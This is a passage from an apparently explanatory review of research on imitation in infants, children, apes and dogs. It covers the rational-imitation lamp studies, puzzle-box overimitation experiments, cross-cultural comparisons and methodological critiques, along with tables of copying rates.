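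The proposal leaves open whether the infant thinks the head is physically necessary. Király and colleagues mean it to cover both hidden properties of an object and social rules about using it, and they compare the head touch to eating with cutlery, which is harder for a child than eating by hand. Similarly, an infant taught to rap the lid of the biscuit jar would learn that one is supposed to rap it, but not whether the rap releases a catch or is just good manners.

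#### With and without eye contact

If infants copy because they think someone is teaching them, their copying should stop being selective when nobody addresses them. The first experiment by Király and colleagues tested this with 69 infants aged 14 months. Half saw the usual demonstration at a table, including the shudder, the request for a blanket and the eye contact. The others were playing with a parent on the floor about two metres away when the adult walked in without looking at them. She sounded a buzzer to get each infant's attention, and a colleague behind a one-way mirror switched on a hidden light to tell her when the infant was watching. She then wrapped the blanket around her shoulders, touched the lamp three times with her forehead and left. All the infants had a turn with the lamp ten minutes later.

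| | Hands free | Hands holding the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 (65 per cent) | 4 of 17 (24 per cent) |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29 per cent) | 8 of 18 (44 per cent) |

The infants the adult addressed copied selectively, at almost the same rates as in 2002. The infants she ignored did not, and if anything copied more often when her hands were busy. The difference between the two patterns is statistically reliable (p = .012), and neither posture nor distraction easily explains it, because the blanket was just as odd and the adult's hands were in the same places whether or not she looked at the infant. The average time infants spent looking at the adult ranged from 32 to 36 seconds across the four groups and did not differ reliably, although this measure does not distinguish looking at her head from looking at her blanket.

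The teaching account also fits less well with how often infants copied an adult who ignored them. Király and colleagues conclude that infants copied the arbitrary action only after a demonstration addressed to them, yet 13 of the 35 ignored infants copied the head touch, compared with 15 of the 34 who were addressed. Infants almost never touch such a lamp with their heads unless they have seen someone do it. Being addressed seems to have affected which demonstrations infants copied more than whether they copied at all. The account does not explain why eight of the 18 infants ignored by an adult with her hands full still copied her, though in so small a group that number may owe a lot to chance.

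Of the 28 infants who copied the head action in this experiment, only three used their foreheads on their first attempt. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, while eight brought their heads to within 10 centimetres of the lamp without touching it. Ten infants tried two or three different versions. Király and colleagues argue that if the infants' motor systems had been resonating with the adult's movement, they should have produced something closer to it, and that the infants must have learned a more abstract goal, such as bringing head and lamp together.

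That is plausible, but clumsiness would produce some of the same variety. About a third of the infants who tried to use their heads failed to light the lamp that way, whereas using a hand always worked. The ten mouth touches should also be treated with some caution, because babies put their mouths to all sorts of things. In one of the studies by Heimann and colleagues, two of 33 infants met the criterion for a head touch before anyone had shown them one.

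#### An absent adult and a lamp that stays dark

In the first experiment, the adult who had addressed the infant was in the room when the infant took its turn, while the adult who had ignored it was not. Infants might have copied to please the person watching. A second experiment, with 45 infants, tested whether the adult's presence explained the copying. All the infants saw the free-hands demonstration with full eye contact. A week later, 9 of 13 infants copied when the adult was present and 9 of 18 when only a parent was there.

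Király and colleagues infer that infants copy to learn rather than to please. The difference between 69 and 50 per cent was not significant, but the groups were so small that the adult's presence could still have raised copying by as much as 50 percentage points. It is clearer that infants can copy without her in the room. In Beisert's study, too, the adult left before the infants' turn, and 10 of the 14 who had seen her act with her hands free copied her.

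The second experiment only partly removes the doubt about the first. The fairest comparison is between infants who saw free hands and then took their turn without the adult. The head touch was copied by 9 of the 18 infants she had addressed and 5 of the 17 she had ignored. The difference is in the expected direction, even though the addressed infants had to remember the action for a week and the ignored infants for only ten minutes. However, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

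A third group in the second experiment saw the adult make full eye contact and bend down, but stop about 2 centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Only one of these 14 infants copied her. So ostensive signals are not enough to make infants copy just anything, but the result does not favor the teaching, posture or rational account over the others. On the teaching account, infants need to see a result before they can treat the odd step as a subgoal. The posture account makes the same prediction because its second condition for copying is a noticeable effect. Paulus's group had already found less copying when the lamp did not light up. Buttelmann and Zmyj add that the original rational account can also explain the finding, because an action that does not light the lamp has a different goal.

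### Repeating the comparison

The argument about mechanisms assumes that infants copy less when the adult's hands are busy. Heimann and colleagues expected to find this, but found no difference in two studies. In the first, children with an average age of 16.6 months came to a laboratory and waited about 28 minutes after the demonstration before their turn. Half the children in each group copied the action. In the second, children of 13.3 months took part at home or in day care after a delay of about ten minutes, and the rates in the two groups were 44 and 41 per cent.

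The following table gives the comparisons with available counts. Heimann and colleagues' figures cover the whole response period, which averaged 39 seconds in the laboratory and 53 seconds in the familiar settings. Beisert and colleagues' figures cover 60 seconds, and the others cover the first 20 seconds.

| Study | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
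| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Király and colleagues, infant addressed | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues, infant ignored | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Gellén and Buttelmann, first turn, head touch with lamp | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
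| Gellén and Buttelmann, all first turns, including the row above | 7 of 37 (19%) | 1 of 38 (3%) |

Differences in procedure might explain why Heimann and colleagues found no selective copying. Their adult covered her hands without shivering or saying that she was cold, so the children had less reason to think that she needed to hold the blanket. Judging by the experiments with tied hands, younger infants seem to need an obvious constraint. But Heimann and colleagues point out that Zmyj's films contained no spoken explanation either, and the 12-month-olds who watched them still copied selectively.

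In the study at home and in day care, the children also had at least 40 seconds to explore the lamp before the demonstration. Children who had already found that a hand works might treat both demonstrations alike. Király and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Pinkham and Jaswal in which infants who already knew an efficient way to work an object did not adopt a less efficient one, even from an adult who addressed them. The home and day-care study also bears on the distraction account. Half the children in its free-hands group saw the adult wrapped in a blanket with her hands showing, and they copied no less than the half who saw no blanket. With about eight children in each half, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

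The two studies were also small. Across both, 12 of 26 children copied the head touch when the model's hands were free, and 17 of 37 copied it when the hands were covered. A true difference of 48 percentage points, as in the 2002 experiment, is therefore very unlikely, but a difference of 20 points is still compatible with the data.

In six separate comparisons, the adult used a lamp and addressed the infant. Across all six, 46 of 79 infants (58 per cent) copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 28 of 95 (29 per cent) copied it when the adult's hands were occupied. Weighting each comparison by its size also gives a rough average difference of 29 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The six results vary only a little more than would be expected by chance in groups of this size, so they could all reflect one moderate effect that some laboratories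 overestimated and others missed.

This average probably overstates the effect. It omits the eye-tracking study, in which the 34 infants did not copy selectively. Including them would lower the average to about 24 points if they were evenly divided between the conditions and showed no difference. The average also omits the 2011 study by Paulus's group, which did find more copying when the adult's hands were free. Each positive result is modest evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large about 2 to 6 per cent of the time, and journals have tended to prefer positive results. A true difference of 15 to 30 points seems the best guess for infants of about 14 months who have an adult's attention and can see why her hands are busy.

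The effect is better established than its explanation. Reasoning about constraints, with or without teaching, explains the tied hands and the locked door better than rival accounts do. The pattern disappears when the adult ignores the infant, which favors the version with teaching. But neither version predicts that infants will ignore free hands raised in the air, or copy a woman whose blanket they have had time to get used to. Nobody has explained those two results convincingly in terms of reasoning, and each comes from a single laboratory. Zmyj and Buttelmann (2013), in *An integrative model of rational imitation in infancy*, combine the rational and motor accounts, and Heimann and colleagues report their view that a final theory will also need social and ostensive factors. Several causes may well be at work at once, but a model that combines them will be difficult to test until it specifies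 how much each contributes.

The pattern also seems to be short-lived. Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, showed the head touch and the sitting action to 293 children of 18, 24 and 36 months. Older children copied more often, but no age group copied significantly more when the adult's hands were free than when they were busy. From 14 to 24 months and beyond, children also became more likely to look at the adult after copying her. Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that copying is becoming a way of relating to the adult as well as of learning what she does.

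## The puzzle-box experiments on copying useless steps

Pressing a lamp with the forehead is an odd way to light it, but it works. Children also copy steps that do nothing, and the first systematic evidence of this came from research on chimpanzees. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) asked why chimpanzees who watch someone use a tool sometimes imitate the movements and sometimes only emulate the result. They suspected that it depends on whether the animal can see how the tool works, so they gave chimpanzees and young children two versions of a puzzle box, one with clear walls and one with opaque walls.

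### The clear box and the opaque box

Both boxes were plastic cubes about 20 centimetres wide, each with two holes. The top hole was covered by a bolt and led only to a barrier inside the box. The front hole was covered by a small door and led to a sloping tube with a reward at the bottom. The demonstrator hit the bolt three times with a metal stick, moved it aside and put the stick into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Everything she did to the top of the box was causally irrelevant, because she could have gone straight to the door.

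The 12 chimpanzees were 2 to 6 years old and lived in a sanctuary in Uganda. The 16 children were 3 and 4 years old and attended nurseries in Scotland. The chimpanzees worked for food and the children for a cartoon sticker. Each watched three demonstrations before the first turn and one more before each of two further turns, then repeated the procedure with the other box. Half of each group began with the opaque box.

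Horner and Whiten calculated what share of each child's or chimpanzee's stick insertions went into the useless hole. The table gives the median for each group.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

These figures are shares of insertions, not of children. Someone who put the stick into each hole once would score 50 per cent, so the typical child used the top hole two to four times as often as the front one. The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box also used the top hole for more than half of their insertions, but they almost stopped using it once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box ignored the top hole from the start and mostly kept ignoring it when the walls were opaque. Each row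 had only six chimpanzees, but chance alone would rarely produce a drop as consistent as the one from 59 to 6 per cent (p = .03).

Copying everything makes sense with the opaque box, because an observer cannot tell which steps matter. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, therefore counts this copying as learning how an object works, not as overimitation. The clear box is the decisive condition because the demonstration is the same, but the observer can see the stick stop at the barrier without reaching the tube. A child who still pokes the top hole is copying a step despite visible evidence that it does nothing.

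That argument requires the evidence to be good enough to use, and the chimpanzees' behavior suggests that it was. Horner and Whiten also checked whether the chimpanzees understood the relevant physics. Given two rakes, only one of which could touch a piece of food, they typically chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. When a transparent barrier blocked one of the rakes, they typically chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent in either test. The children did not take these tests, and Horner and Whiten relied on earlier research to claim that preschoolers know as much. The children also couldn't see the sticker, because the tube was black in both boxes. They could see that the stick never reached the tube from above, but they may still have thought the step had some other effect.

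The children also copied details. The demonstrator either pushed or dragged the bolt out, and either lifted or slid the door, and nearly every child used the method they had seen for both. The chimpanzees tended to copy how she opened the door but paid little attention to how she removed the bolt. Most of them found that the stick fitted through a gap behind the bolt, and only five ever removed the bolt.

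Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, and they were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main study she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The children still copied her, and before calling her back they typically put the bolt and door back in place, which removed any visible sign of how they had got the sticker.

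### The need for a baseline

No child in this study had a turn without first seeing a demonstration, so some of the pokes into the top hole may not have been copied. Poking a stick into a hole is an obvious thing to try, as was pushing the button, which most of Meltzoff's infants did without having seen anyone do it.

Horner and Whiten showed children two ways of moving the bolt, which partly makes up for the missing group. Children pushed or dragged the bolt out depending on which they had seen, so they clearly learned the method from the adult. But this doesn't show how many of them would have moved the bolt anyway.

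A claim of overimitation therefore needs a baseline, which is the rate at which similar people perform the useless step without a demonstration. The effect of the demonstration is the rate after a demonstration minus this baseline. A copying rate of 84 per cent would be weak evidence if the baseline were 70 per cent, but strong evidence if it were 15 per cent.

The second case is roughly what happened at Edinburgh Zoo. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues put a transparent puzzle box among the games in a visitor area. When a visitor reached the next game, an experimenter posing as another visitor moved the bolt, poked the top hole several times, opened the door and used a magnetic probe to take out a laminated note. She laughed as she read it, put everything back and walked away. She gave no instructions and performed the sequence only once. A second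 experimenter watched from behind a video display.

Of the 100 people who saw her, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not seen anyone use the box. The demonstration therefore raised the rate from 15% to 84%, a difference of 69 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. People again copied details, and 78 of the 84 moved the bolt in the way they had seen. The experimenters questioned the participants afterwards and found that none had realised they were in an experiment.

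The baseline has some weaknesses. The experimenters recorded only visitors who got the note out, so someone who poked at the top hole for a while and gave up would not appear in the figures. They also moved some visitors into the comparison group for starting on the box before the demonstration could begin, and these people may be more confident with puzzles than most. Both experimenters knew who had seen the demonstration when they recorded what each visitor did. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole 69-point difference, but they might explain some of it.

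The zoo study is also evidence that overimitation is not purely a laboratory artefact. Hoehl and colleagues accept this, but still suspect that most experiments find more copying than children would do in daily life. They point out that a child in a laboratory may want to show that it was paying attention, or may think the task is a game with rules. In two studies, researchers watched children aged about 3 to 5 after the official experiment had ended, and got opposite results. In one, the children kept copying the useless steps even when they were short of time. In the other, most of them had copied during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once it was over.

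A baseline is just as useful when children seem not to copy. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which 5-year-olds first saw an adult get a reward efficiently and then saw a second adult add useless steps. Some of the children performed some of those steps, but no more than children do without a demonstration. Without the baseline, those few children would have looked like overimitators.

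### From toddlers to adults

Psychologists disagree about when overimitation begins, partly because they define it differently. Some say it begins in the second year of life, when children start to copy an adult who opens a box with a tool although a hand would be easier. Hoehl and colleagues exclude such cases because the tool does open the box, so using it is inefficient rather than useless. Whiten and colleagues, who use a similarly narrow definition, say overimitation begins at 3 to 4 years of age.

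Children's copying of useless steps becomes harder to disrupt between ages 3 and 5. In *Imitation of causally opaque versus causally transparent tool use* (2007), McGuigan, Whiten and colleagues showed 3- and 5-year-olds how to get a reward from a clear or an opaque box. After watching a live adult, both age groups copied the useless steps with either box, as in the original study. After watching a video, the 5-year-olds still copied them but the 3-year-olds left them out.

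The video result is a little surprising. If 3-year-olds copied as a precaution when unsure how a box worked, they should have copied more from a video, which shows less than a live demonstration. But with a video, the adult also isn't in the room, so the result might reflect either what the children could see or who was with them.

Children copied more useless steps at 5 than at 3. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they copied such steps only because they did not yet understand simple mechanisms, since a 5-year-old is better placed than a 2-year-old to see that a stick cannot act through a barrier. The rise led McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, to ask whether much younger children would be more selective about what they copied, and they tested children of 23 and 30 months with clear and opaque boxes.

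The increase seems to continue well past childhood. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, report that adults in earlier experiments copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did. They remark that researchers had largely overlooked this finding, although such copying is harder to explain in adults, who have less to learn about ordinary objects.

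At the zoo, by contrast, the 35 adults who saw the demonstration copied about as much as the children aged 4 to 9 and 10 to 15. Visitors of all ages seldom performed the useless steps unprompted. However, an increase with age would have been hard to detect, because scores ran from 0 to 2 and the median in every age group was already 2. The youngest group also included 9-year-olds, so the results provide little evidence about the preschool years. They do show that adults still overimitate, even when nobody seems to be watching.

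### Australia, the Kalahari and the Congo Basin

Almost all the early evidence came from children in rich, industrialised countries, whose parents often teach them how things work by showing them. Children raised this way might learn to treat whatever an adult does with an object as a lesson. In 2010 Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli tested this by comparing children from Brisbane with San (Bushman) children from two remote communities in the Kalahari, where adults rarely teach this way. They expected the San children to copy less.

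The 32 children in Nielsen and Tomaselli's first experiment were 2 to 6 years old, and each was given three boxes to open. Half of the children first saw an adult perform a useless step on each box, such as wiping a stick three times across the lid, before opening it with the stick. These children performed the useless step on an average of 2.69 boxes, compared with 0.13 for children who had seen no demonstration. Among those who saw the demonstrations, the San children copied the step on an average of 2.88 boxes and the Brisbane children on 2.50. With only eight children in each of these two groups, a moderate cultural difference could have gone undetected, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted.

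These boxes were opaque, so by the strict definition the copying might just be sensible caution. A second experiment, with 62 San children aged 2 to 13 in a settlement near Kimberley, South Africa, is a better test. Twenty-eight of the children tried the boxes before seeing any demonstration, and ten worked out how to open all three by hand. The adult then showed them the longer method. All ten copied every useless step and used the stick on every box. They had already opened the boxes without these steps, so they didn't need to see inside to know the steps were unnecessary.

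Across the whole experiment, the children copied the useless step on an average of 2.79 of the three boxes if they saw the demonstration first and 2.75 if they explored the boxes first. It also made no difference whether the demonstrator was from their own community or a foreign visitor. Every child aged 6 or over copied the step on all three boxes, and the younger ones copied it on an average of 2.65, which fits the increase with age in other countries.

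Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that all the non-Western groups in earlier studies had a long history of close contact with Western cultures. They worked in the rainforest of the Central African Republic with the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, and their neighbours the Ngandu, who farm. Aka children, Ngandu children and Aka adults saw a demonstration of how to retrieve a reward, with useless steps included.

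According to the review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, the Aka children, aged 4 to 7, overimitated far less than Ngandu children of the same age and less than Aka adults. The review adds that participants were still more likely to perform the useless steps than not, whereas Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, take the study to show that children without formal schooling begin to overimitate only at about seven.

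On either account, the Aka result counts against the idea that all young children overimitate to the same degree. The comparison with the Ngandu is particularly useful because the two peoples are neighbours and the same researchers tested both, whereas a comparison between Aka and Scottish children would also involve different experimenters and settings. But Aka adults copied more than Aka children, so people who grow up among the Aka do seem to acquire the habit, and cultures may differ more in when overimitation appears than in whether it appears.

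Four studies in the review, by Nielsen and his colleagues, tested San, Aboriginal Australian and Brisbane children, and none found a difference between the hunter-gatherer children and the others. Low rates of copying useless steps also occur outside hunter-gatherer societies. Frick and colleagues gave 208 French and Serbian children aged 5 to 12 a tall jar with a toy in a small bucket at the bottom, a pipe cleaner and a piece of string. To get the toy, the children had to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. Those who didn't think of this watched an adult make the hook. For some of them, the adult first wound the string around the jar, which did nothing. Only about a third of those children copied this step.

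Their culture can't be the whole reason, since European children usually copy much more than this. In the jar task, the string had no part in the solution, whereas most boxes require the same stick for the useless and the useful steps, which draws attention to everything the adult does with it. Unlike in the usual box task, the children had also just failed and knew exactly what they were missing. Frick and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of overimitation studies used Horner and Whiten's box, so that box may partly explain the high rates in the literature.

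### Bonobos and dogs

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees did not copy the useless steps once they could see inside the box. In *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie argue that the task was a poor test of whether apes copy actions. The chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, and a chimpanzee or child that pokes the top hole may have noticed that something happens there without copying the poke itself. Comparison with a group that sees no demonstration doesn't rule this out, because nobody has drawn that group's attention to the hole.

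Clay and Tennie therefore used hand gestures that moved nothing. A demonstrator held a small wooden box and either rubbed the lid with the back of her hand and rotated her wrist in the air, or traced a cross on the lid and ran a finger around its edge. She then opened the box and took out a reward. After three demonstrations, 21 of 27 children aged 3 to 5 copied at least one gesture from the first pair, and 21 of 26 copied at least one from the second. None of the 19 children who saw the box opened without gestures made any of them. None of the 46 bonobos copied a gesture, which puts the true rate for bonobos in this situation below about 8 per cent.

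Each child and bonobo received a replica box that did not open. This makes the children's copying less puzzling, because a child who has pulled at a box without success has some reason to try everything the adult did. But the bonobos had the same reason, so the stuck box does not explain the difference between the species.

Other studies of apes have had similar results. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) argues against any sharp divide between human and ape psychology, but it too reports no evidence so far that apes copy visibly useless actions. However, the demonstrators in these studies were human, so the children watched a member of their own species and the apes did not.

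Dogs in these experiments also watch a different species, but one they live with, and they do copy some useless actions. Mackie and Huber (2023), in *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task*, had dog owners get down on their hands and knees, touch two coloured dots on a wall with their noses, and then nose open a sliding door more than a metre from the dots, with a piece of sausage behind it. Over four turns, 32 of the 58 dogs touched a dot at least once.

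The 2023 study had no control group that went without a demonstration of the dots. In earlier experiments with the same equipment, 2 of 30 dogs touched a dot after seeing their owner open only the door. Those dogs had one turn each, so the fair comparison is with the first turn in the 2023 study, when 14 of 58 dogs touched a dot. The difference between 7 and 24 per cent is only suggestive in groups of this size.

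The order in which the dogs acted is more informative. When a dog both touched a dot and got the sausage in the same turn, it took the sausage first 85 per cent of the time, although its owner had always touched the dots first. A dog that has already eaten is unlikely to be touching a dot to open the door. It might still have hoped that the dots would produce more sausage, so Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, replaced the food with a ball that stayed in the room once the dog had it.

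The owner in the new task crouched inside a large open box, opened a bucket with the ball in it, and then crouched inside the box again. Of the 81 dogs, 28 saw no demonstration. Another 28 saw their owner's demonstrations, and 25 saw the demonstrations after practising both actions themselves, so that they knew the ball came from the bucket and nothing came from the box. Each dog had four turns, and Mackie and Huber scored its interest in the box separately before and after it got the ball. Their published counts add up as follows:

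| What the dog did | Demonstration after practice | Demonstration only | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached, touched or entered the box | 77 of 200 (39%) | 86 of 224 (38%) | 48 of 224 (21%) |
| Put at least one paw inside it | 13 of 200 (7%) | 15 of 224 (7%) | 6 of 224 (3%) |

Subtracting the baseline leaves an effect of about 17 percentage points for showing any interest in the box, and only about 4 points for stepping into it. The first figure is hard to call copying because it includes dogs that merely walked up to the box. Mackie and Huber's comparison of dogs with Horner and Whiten's children doesn't work, because the dogs' rates in earlier experiments (49 and 59 per cent) are shares of dogs, while the children's rate (70 to 80 per cent) is a share of insertions. The zoo visitors are a better standard, and the demonstration affected them far more than the dogs.

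Practice changed when the dogs went to the box, but not how often. Dogs without practice mostly went to it before they had the ball, and dogs with practice were more likely than the others to go afterwards. Mackie and Huber conclude that the dogs without practice partly misunderstood the task, while those with practice had a separate, social reason for copying. Their comparison with the control dogs exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a dog that never got the ball scored zero for the period afterwards, and the control dogs got it on fewer than half of their turns. If we count only the turns on which a dog got the ball, dogs with practice then went to the box on 30 of 82, dogs that had seen only the demonstration on 20 of 77, and control dogs on 8 of 51. The groups are still in the same order, but the number of visits is fairly small.

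### How the method shapes the result

The dogs' scores illustrate a more general problem. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue that experiments differ in their scoring, instructions, rewards and demonstrators, which makes it hard to tell whether a finding reflects how children imitate or how the experiment was run.

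Researchers often score each useless step as either copied or not. If an adult taps a box three times with a stick held in three fingers, a child who grips the stick in its fist and taps once gets the same score as a child who reproduces the action exactly. Many scoring systems also ignore the order of the steps. Marin and colleagues object that these details can be the whole point of a practice, as in a prayer that people must say a set number of times or a bow whose depth depends on who is being greeted. A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a child who has learned such a practice from one who has learned only its general form.

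The threshold for counting a child as a copier can also change the main result. In Clay and Tennie's experiment, 42 of 53 children (79 per cent) copied at least one of the two gestures, but only 15 (28 per cent) copied both. Both figures are far above the zero in the control group, so the finding that children copy useless gestures holds under either threshold. Comparisons between ages or cultures depend more on the choice. A lenient rule can push every group close to the maximum and hide a real difference, as may have happened at the zoo, while a strict rule can create an apparent difference if one group finds the movements harder. Frick and colleagues counted a child as copying only if the child closed a full circle of string around the jar before touching the pipe cleaner, which probably contributed to their low figure.

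Prompts are less visible in published reports. When children ask questions, researchers usually answer with a stock phrase such as "do it however you want" or an encouragement to have a go. The first signals that other methods are acceptable, while the second leaves open whether the child should copy. Marin and colleagues note that researchers rarely report what else children say or how the adults respond, although some children try to correct the demonstrator. An adult's reaction to one remark might influence what the child does afterwards.

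Most of the tasks also offer a reward, such as a sticker, and wanting it badly might make a child either hurry straight to the door or repeat every step for fear of missing the one that matters. Children often don't know whether they may keep what they find, and Marin and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may affect their motivation. Nearly all the tasks also end in something visible, such as an open box. Many rituals have no visible result, so the experiments may be a poor guide to the kind of copying that keeps rituals going.

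The demonstrator is usually an adult the child has just met. When studies have used parents, teachers, puppets or robots instead, children have copied familiar people more in some and strangers or non-human demonstrators more in others. Experimenters also vary in how long they play with a child beforehand, and they seldom report it. Marin and colleagues do not estimate how much any of this matters, and better methods are unlikely to eliminate a difference as large as the one at the zoo. Their warning matters more for comparisons between species. The children at the puzzle box watched an unfamiliar adult of their own species, the bonobos watched a human, and the dogs watched the person they live with, so the experiments varied the learner's relationship to the demonstrator as well as the learner's species.

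## Whether children think the useless steps are necessary

The simplest explanation for copying a useless step is that the child doesn't know it is useless. *The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) named overimitation and defended this explanation when most psychologists attributed the copying to sociability or habit. Its hypothesis, automatic causal encoding, is that children register every intentional step an adult takes on a new object as causally necessary, even when they can see that the step does nothing.

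### From an adult's action to a belief about the object

Suppose a child watches an adult deliberately pull a bolt out of a clear box, open a door and take out a toy. According to the hypothesis, the child stores this as a chain of changes in the box, in which removing the bolt and opening the door both help cause the toy to come free. When the child wants the toy, it works through the chain and treats removing the bolt as a subgoal, just like opening the door.

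This would usually serve a child well, because many everyday objects are causally opaque and adults seldom do pointless things to them on purpose. If nine of the ten steps in a routine are necessary, a child who copies all ten wastes one step, while a child who leaves out one at random fails nine times in ten.

But that is an argument for copying the steps, not for believing in them. A weaker hypothesis, which Whiten and colleagues call "copy-all, refine later", gives the child the same advantage without the false belief. The child copies everything at first, perhaps while unsure what each step is for, and drops the unnecessary steps as it gains experience. A third possibility is that the child knows the step does nothing and copies it for social reasons. The three explanations make different predictions:

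| Situation | The child believes the step is necessary | The child copies now and refines later | The child copies to please the adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone with the box | Copies | Copies | Has less reason to copy |
| In a hurry | Copies | Copies if still unsure | Has less reason to copy |
| Has already opened the box without the step | Copies only if the demonstration overrides that experience | Leaves the step out | May still copy |

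### Training, hurry and a direct warning

Lyons, Young and Keil began by teaching 63 children aged 3 to 5 to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar see-through containers. With all but one container, he added a pointless step, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which steps he had needed to do and which were silly, and praised them for right answers. Then he brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, used both useful and useless steps to get a toy turtle out of it, told the child to get it out "however you want", and left the room.

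Each child tried two of these three objects. Another 62 children had the training but saw no demonstration. Seeing a demonstration multiplied the odds of a child performing the useless step by 147 on the Puzzle Box, by 22 on the Cage and by 5 on the Dome. The test statistics for the Puzzle Box correspond to 36 of 38 children performing it with a demonstration and 6 of 55 without. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the others.

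The children did not copy every detail. The experimenter sometimes used an awkward handle on top of the Cage to turn a basket inside it, which was a useless step. Of the children who saw this and copied the turning, 78 per cent turned the basket in an easier way. Lyons, Young and Keil argue that children who save effort like this must think the turning itself is necessary. That doesn't quite follow, since a child who thinks one is supposed to turn the basket could also look for the easiest way to do it. The experimenter asked for judgements only about the training containers, so the children may have recognised that the steps on the new objects were useless and performed them anyway.

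To see what the children would do in a hurry, the experimenter told them the study was over and gave them a prize. After an assistant brought the objects back for the next child, the experimenter pretended to worry that she had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he rushed to get ready. The share of children who copied the useless steps did not fall reliably on the Cage or the Dome. On the Puzzle Box it fell from nearly all to a little under half, still about four times the rate without a demonstration.

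Lyons, Young and Keil stress that much copying remained, and point out that the children had handled other objects in between and might have forgotten some steps. But on the object that had produced the most copying, about half the children dropped the useless step, which the hypothesis implies they could not help performing. In the other study that observed preschoolers after an experiment had officially ended, most switched to the efficient method, which fits the hypothesis even less well. Hoehl and colleagues report that adults in a similar follow-up also performed fewer useless steps.

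In a test meant to be harder, the experimenter directly warned 29 new children, with an average age of just over 4, that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. Lyons, Young and Keil report that the warning made no difference. Their figures for the Puzzle Box correspond to 12 of 15 children copying, against 36 of 38 without the warning. This fall from 95 to 80 per cent is not significant in a group this small, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

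Other warnings have worked better. In a study of 3- to 6-year-olds that Hoehl and colleagues describe, Moraru and colleagues told children after the demonstration that some of the steps had been silly and that they should try not to do them. These children copied less than those who heard only that it was their turn or that they could use any method. The wording may explain why this warning worked better than Lyons's. Moraru's experimenter said that some steps definitely were silly, while Lyons's said only that he *might* do something silly, so a child who was unsure about the bolt had good reason to include it.

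### Parts that do not touch

If children copy useless steps because they misunderstand the mechanism, they should stop when no mechanism could work. Even young infants expect one object to move another only by touching it. Lyons, Young and Keil therefore built the Igloo, an object in two halves with a removable connector. The experimenter performed a useless step on one half and took the turtle from the other. The 29 children were the same ones who heard the warning, but they saw the Igloo first.

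The published statistics are consistent with 8 of 14 children copying the useless step when the halves were connected and 3 of 15 when they were not (p = .04). Without the connector, children performed the step no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This is the paper's best evidence that causal beliefs matter, because a child who copies for fun or to please the adult has no obvious reason to care whether the halves are connected. But the difference is only five children. The connector may also have changed what children thought the task was, since a child learning "how to open the Igloo" might reasonably ignore what the adult did to a separate object.

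Later studies found a similar pattern when children were alone. In a 2014 experiment by Hoehl and others, 5-year-olds copied clapping, or tapping a rod on the palm, less often than useless actions on the box itself. But children copy gestures in the air when the experimenter stays, as in Clay and Tennie's study. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that social pressure matters most when a step makes no causal sense.

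In Simpson and Riggs (2011), *Three- and 4-year-olds encode modeled actions in two ways*, some children saw the experimenter take a block out of a clear box and then open a useless hatch. Most of the children who had their turn straight away still opened the hatch, and the order of the two steps made no reliable difference. Opening the hatch after the block was out could not have helped to get it out, so this copying is hard to explain as a belief that the step was necessary, although a child might remember the steps in the wrong order.

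### Copying that costs the child something

Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011), in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, tested whether children would still copy useless steps when copying put them at a disadvantage. They gave 64 children aged 4 and 5 the same kind of training and let them open a new box with a useless bolt. Each child then raced Felix, an orangutan puppet, to win the toy, with each opening one half of the box. Felix skipped the useless steps, but a cardboard barrier hid him from view. Copying fell slightly but stayed above 60 per cent.

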